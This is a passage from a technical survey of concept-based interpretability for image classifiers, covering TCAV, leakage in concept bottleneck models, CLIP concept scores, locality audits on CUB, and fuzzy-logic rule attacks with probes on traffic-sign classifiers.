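A grey patch with the exact outline of a wheel still shows the wheel's shape and position, so a larger rectangle or a realistic fill would be safer. The truck score may also stay high because other evidence, such as the cargo box, is enough by itself. The engineer would have to hide both the wheels and the cargo box to find out.

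Kim and colleagues proposed a test of use that works on a network's internal numbers. They called it TCAV, for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. A concept activation vector $v$ is the direction of a detector that they trained on example pictures of a concept. If $h_c(z)$ is the score for class $c$ at the internal values $z$, the sensitivity to the concept is

$$S_c(z) = \nabla h_c(z) \cdot v ,$$

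which is positive if a small step along $v$ raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with positive sensitivity. Repeating the procedure with random pictures in place of the concept's examples shows how large a score can arise by chance.

This calculation is simple for the ResNet18's final embedding because the head computes class scores as $Az + b$. The gradient for "truck" is the row $A_{truck}$ for every picture, so the TCAV score can only be 0% or 100%. With $v = M^{\top}u$ from the alignment map, the test takes one dot product and no pictures. An engineer would have to use an earlier layer to find differences between individual trucks.

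The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which a picture's embedding moves when the concept is added. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first recording wheels plus road and the second recording road alone. Subtracting the second from the first best detects wheels, so the detecting direction is (1, −1). But adding wheels to a picture moves its embedding by (1, 0). If the truck score equals the second number, adding wheels has no effect on it, but a step along (1, −1) lowers it, so TCAV would wrongly indicate that wheels count against "truck". Comparing a picture's embeddings before and after hiding the wheels gives a more trustworthy direction.

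Canizales and colleagues erase concepts from an embedding and run the head again, which also tests whether the classifier uses those concepts. Like TCAV at the final embedding, this method tests only the head.

### Leakage: scores that contain more than their names

Concept bottlenecks let researchers study readability separately from use. In a bottleneck, the class prediction depends only on a list of concept scores, so the model certainly uses them, but the score named "wheels" may not depend on wheels.

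Researchers speak of leakage when a concept score contains information that the concept doesn't. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) separates two forms. In inter-concept leakage, the score for one concept carries extra information about other concepts. In task leakage, it carries extra information about the class. If $C_i$ is the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ its score and $Y$ the class, task leakage means

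$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. For example, a yes/no label for "wheels" can separate vehicles from animals, but it can't separate a truck from a car if both show their wheels. A "wheels" score that is usually 0.30 on trucks and 0.28 on cars can do so, and the extra information has leaked in.

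*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage by training two simple classifiers on the same few concepts, one using the true labels and the other using the model's scores. If the classifier trained on the scores performs better, the difference counts as leakage. In the paper's example, a model predicts whether a person is male, and its concept "young" has come to encode the name of a basketball team.

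High accuracy does not rule out leakage and may result from it. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced the learned concept directions in bottlenecks with random ones. The learned directions gave only marginally higher accuracy than the same number of random ones, and with more random directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. This supports the earlier doubt about whether the 93.8% accuracy of Moayeri and colleagues' RIVAL10 bottleneck depended on what its 28 scores meant.

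*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) gave meaningless names to the concepts in VLG-CBM, a bottleneck model that learns from automatically generated concept labels. In some examples, one or two of these concepts were enough to predict the class correctly. The labelling procedure assigned each concept only to pictures of certain classes, so even a meaningless name carried information about the class. An engineer could run a similar check on Con_spec by replacing each of the 18 concepts with a random phrase. If predicates using random phrases separated trucks from cats as reliably as those using "wheels" and "ears", the separation would not be evidence that "wheels" and "ears" have their ordinary meaning.

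### CLIP's scores within one class

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* found that pictures of the same class had nearly identical scores whether or not a part was visible. The comparison also included pictures of another class that never has the part. The MonumAI dataset contains photographs of monuments, with parts such as arches and columns. The scores appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

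| Pictures | Same class, part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the group without the part had the higher average. Chance would give 50%. On ImageNet, changing the class lowered the score by 4.4 points, and hiding the part lowered it by 0.2. An embedding that encoded only the class would produce close to the same result. These scores come directly from CLIP, so no alignment map could have lost the detail.

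Among pictures of the same class, the raw score had an AUROC between 0.485 and 0.550, where 0.5 is chance. This is compatible with the values close to 1 that Moayeri and colleagues reported for parts such as wheels, because they compared pictures across all ten RIVAL10 classes. A score that detected only whether a picture showed a vehicle would do very well on that comparison.

The within-class comparison may be somewhat too harsh. Pictures that don't show a part include many more close-ups, which the researchers believe raised those pictures' scores. They also tried a repair that gives more weight to the parts of CLIP's image encoder whose activity overlaps with the true outlines of concepts. This raised the AUROC only to between 0.533 and 0.596. Accuracy in a bottleneck fell by less than one percentage point on all three datasets, so the classification hardly depended on the information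 that the repair removed. The repair also needs outlines, which removes much of the saving from using text.

### Which part of the picture does a score depend on?

A concept score respects locality if it depends only on the region where the concept would appear. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that models can violate locality even when the training data contain no shortcuts. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) therefore tries to tie each concept to the relevant image regions during training.

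*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. Its bottlenecks use ordinary image encoders instead of CLIP, but the labels raise the same problem as the RIVAL10 rules. Most work on CUB gives every picture of a species the same 112 concept labels, chosen by majority vote. A model can get all of these right by recognising the species and outputting that species' labels. These shared labels match people's labels for the individual pictures only about 82% of the time.

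Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the picture each concept score could depend on. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the scores alone.

| Area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
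| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

A classifier that received people's concept labels for each picture reached only 37.5%. So the scores in the first row contain much more information about the species than the labelled concepts do, and most of the extra information comes from outside a small patch. Some of it may be legitimate, because a yes/no label can't express exactly how curved a beak is. The small patches also miss shapes and patterns too large to fit in them, and the networks differ in more than patch size.

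Even with small patches, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts mostly depended on the head, which identifies the species well. When Saralajew and colleagues trained on labels for individual pictures instead, the peak score for body concepts fell near the body in 46% of cases, up from 18%. A similar shortcut on RIVAL10 would be a "wheels" score that depends on the driver's cab.

In the patch-based model, blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the concept score by 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, and blurring an unrelated part still lowered it by about 0.28. In a concept embedding model, which also passes hidden numbers to the head, blurring lowered the score by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. A person watching this model's concept scores would have missed most of what changed its answer. With an alignment map, the class score could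 likewise change while the mapped "wheels" score stays almost the same.

Correcting a concept by hand is another intervention. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* reports high class accuracy after such corrections. This is evidence that the class prediction uses the concepts, but not that the original concept scores came from the right part of the picture.

### Detectors trained on labelled images

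Labelled images can define a concept without CLIP's text encoder. Dankworth and colleagues attach their small linear classifiers, called probes, to up to three layers of the network under test. They search for pixel changes that break a rule, then retrain the network on the altered images. In an earlier position paper, they had only hypothesised that this would help.

Fuzzy logic gives the rule a truth value that changes gradually with the pixels, so standard attack programs can lower it step by step. An ordinary attack only has to change the class, but an attack that breaks "red and octagonal imply stop sign" must do so while the probes still detect red and an octagon. To break "not octagonal implies not stop sign", an attack must make the probe stop detecting an octagon while the classifier still predicts "stop sign", which an ordinary attack would not search for.

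The experiments used handwritten digits, German traffic signs and a biased version of the traffic signs. To create the bias, the researchers pasted a small coloured rectangle onto each training picture, with a different colour for each class, so that a network could learn the colours instead of the signs. They tested five network designs and trained each five times. For retraining, they used equal numbers of ordinary and attacked pictures.

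The control attack changed pictures in the opposite direction, so that the rules held more strongly. If both directions had helped equally, the benefit would have come from training on altered pictures in general. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the five network designs.

| Test pictures | No retraining | Ordinary attack | Breaking rules | Strengthening rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.975 | 0.984 | 0.969 | 0.954 |
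| Signs | 0.916 | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.959 |
| Signs, biased training | 0.526 | 0.946 | 0.953 | 0.946 |
| Attacked digits | 0.203 | 0.981 | 0.949 | 0.933 |
| Attacked signs | 0.035 | 0.863 | 0.780 | 0.765 |
| Attacked signs, biased training | 0.032 | 0.857 | 0.780 | 0.766 |

Ordinary attack training gave the most robust network in all 15 combinations of design and dataset. The last three rows use the same PGD attack as that training, which partly explains its lead. Retraining on broken rules still made the networks far more robust than no retraining.

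For bias, Dankworth and colleagues report a significant improvement over ordinary attack training on the larger models. The average gain is 0.007, and no design gained more than 0.020. The vision transformer improved most clearly, from 0.926 to 0.939, with little variation between runs. For the other designs, the difference is zero or well within the usual variation.

Nearly all of the recovery from 0.526 happened regardless of the attack used. The comparison doesn't include networks retrained only on ordinary pictures. If the ordinary half of the retraining set had no rectangles, those pictures could account for much of the recovery.

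### A satisfied rule in a biased network

The results for the biased networks also bear on the claim about right reasons. Before retraining, the vision transformer complied with the rules in 87% of checks, even though its F1 score was only 0.132. That score was presumably measured on signs without the coloured rectangle, because a network that had learned the colours would do well on signs with it. Across the five designs, compliance ranged from 87% to 95%.

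Dankworth and colleagues conclude that compliance doesn't show that a network uses a rule, and they don't treat it as a main measure of success. Compliance is high partly because the rules cover only eight kinds of sign. For any other sign, the network complies as long as it predicts none of the eight and the probes don't detect the full set of properties for any of them.

After the transformer was retrained on broken rules, its F1 score rose to 0.939 but its compliance fell to 83%. The drop may come from outdated probes rather than from the transformer following the rules less. The researchers kept the old probes while the network's internal values changed, so some probes no longer measured what they had before. In the VGG-16 design trained on unbiased signs, the average F1 score of the symbol probes fell from 0.653 to 0.015. Retraining a network therefore requires retraining its probes,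 just as it requires refitting an alignment map.

Labels solve some of CLIP's problems. The probes for "circle" and "octagon", two words that text embeddings may not separate, reached F1 scores of 0.97 or more in all five designs before retraining. The test pictures came from the same generator as the training pictures, so accuracy on photographs of real signs could be lower. Labels also let an engineer measure each detector's error before using it in a rule.

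The effort required depends on the concept. A program can draw any number of octagons and digits, but realistic wheels on realistic trucks are much harder to generate, so people would probably have to label photographs. Rare concepts need special attention. Some traffic symbols appeared in as few as 15 of the 7,227 generated pictures, and the symbol probes averaged F1 scores between 0.22 and 0.65. A rule for stop signs that requires the word "STOP" is unreliable if the probe usually misses the word. Human labels also contain errors. On CUB, only one worker labelled each picture, and workers sometimes marked a body colour when only the head was visible.

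An accurate probe shows only that a concept can be read from the network's activations. In the biased vision transformer, the probe for octagons had an F1 score of 0.998 and the probe for red had a score that rounded to 1.000, although the network classified most signs wrongly. At least one of the probed layers contained the information, but the predictions did not depend on it enough to identify the signs. To test whether the classifier uses shape, an engineer has to change the shape of a sign and measure any change in the class score.

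Violating the rule "not octagonal implies not stop sign" comes close to testing whether the classifier uses the octagon concept. If a small pixel change switches off the octagon probe and the network still predicts "stop sign", the prediction did not depend on the internal signal that the probe measures. But the change may have changed the probe's output without affecting how the rest of the network processes the shape. Replacing the octagon in the picture with a circle, while keeping the colour and the word, would avoid this ambiguity.
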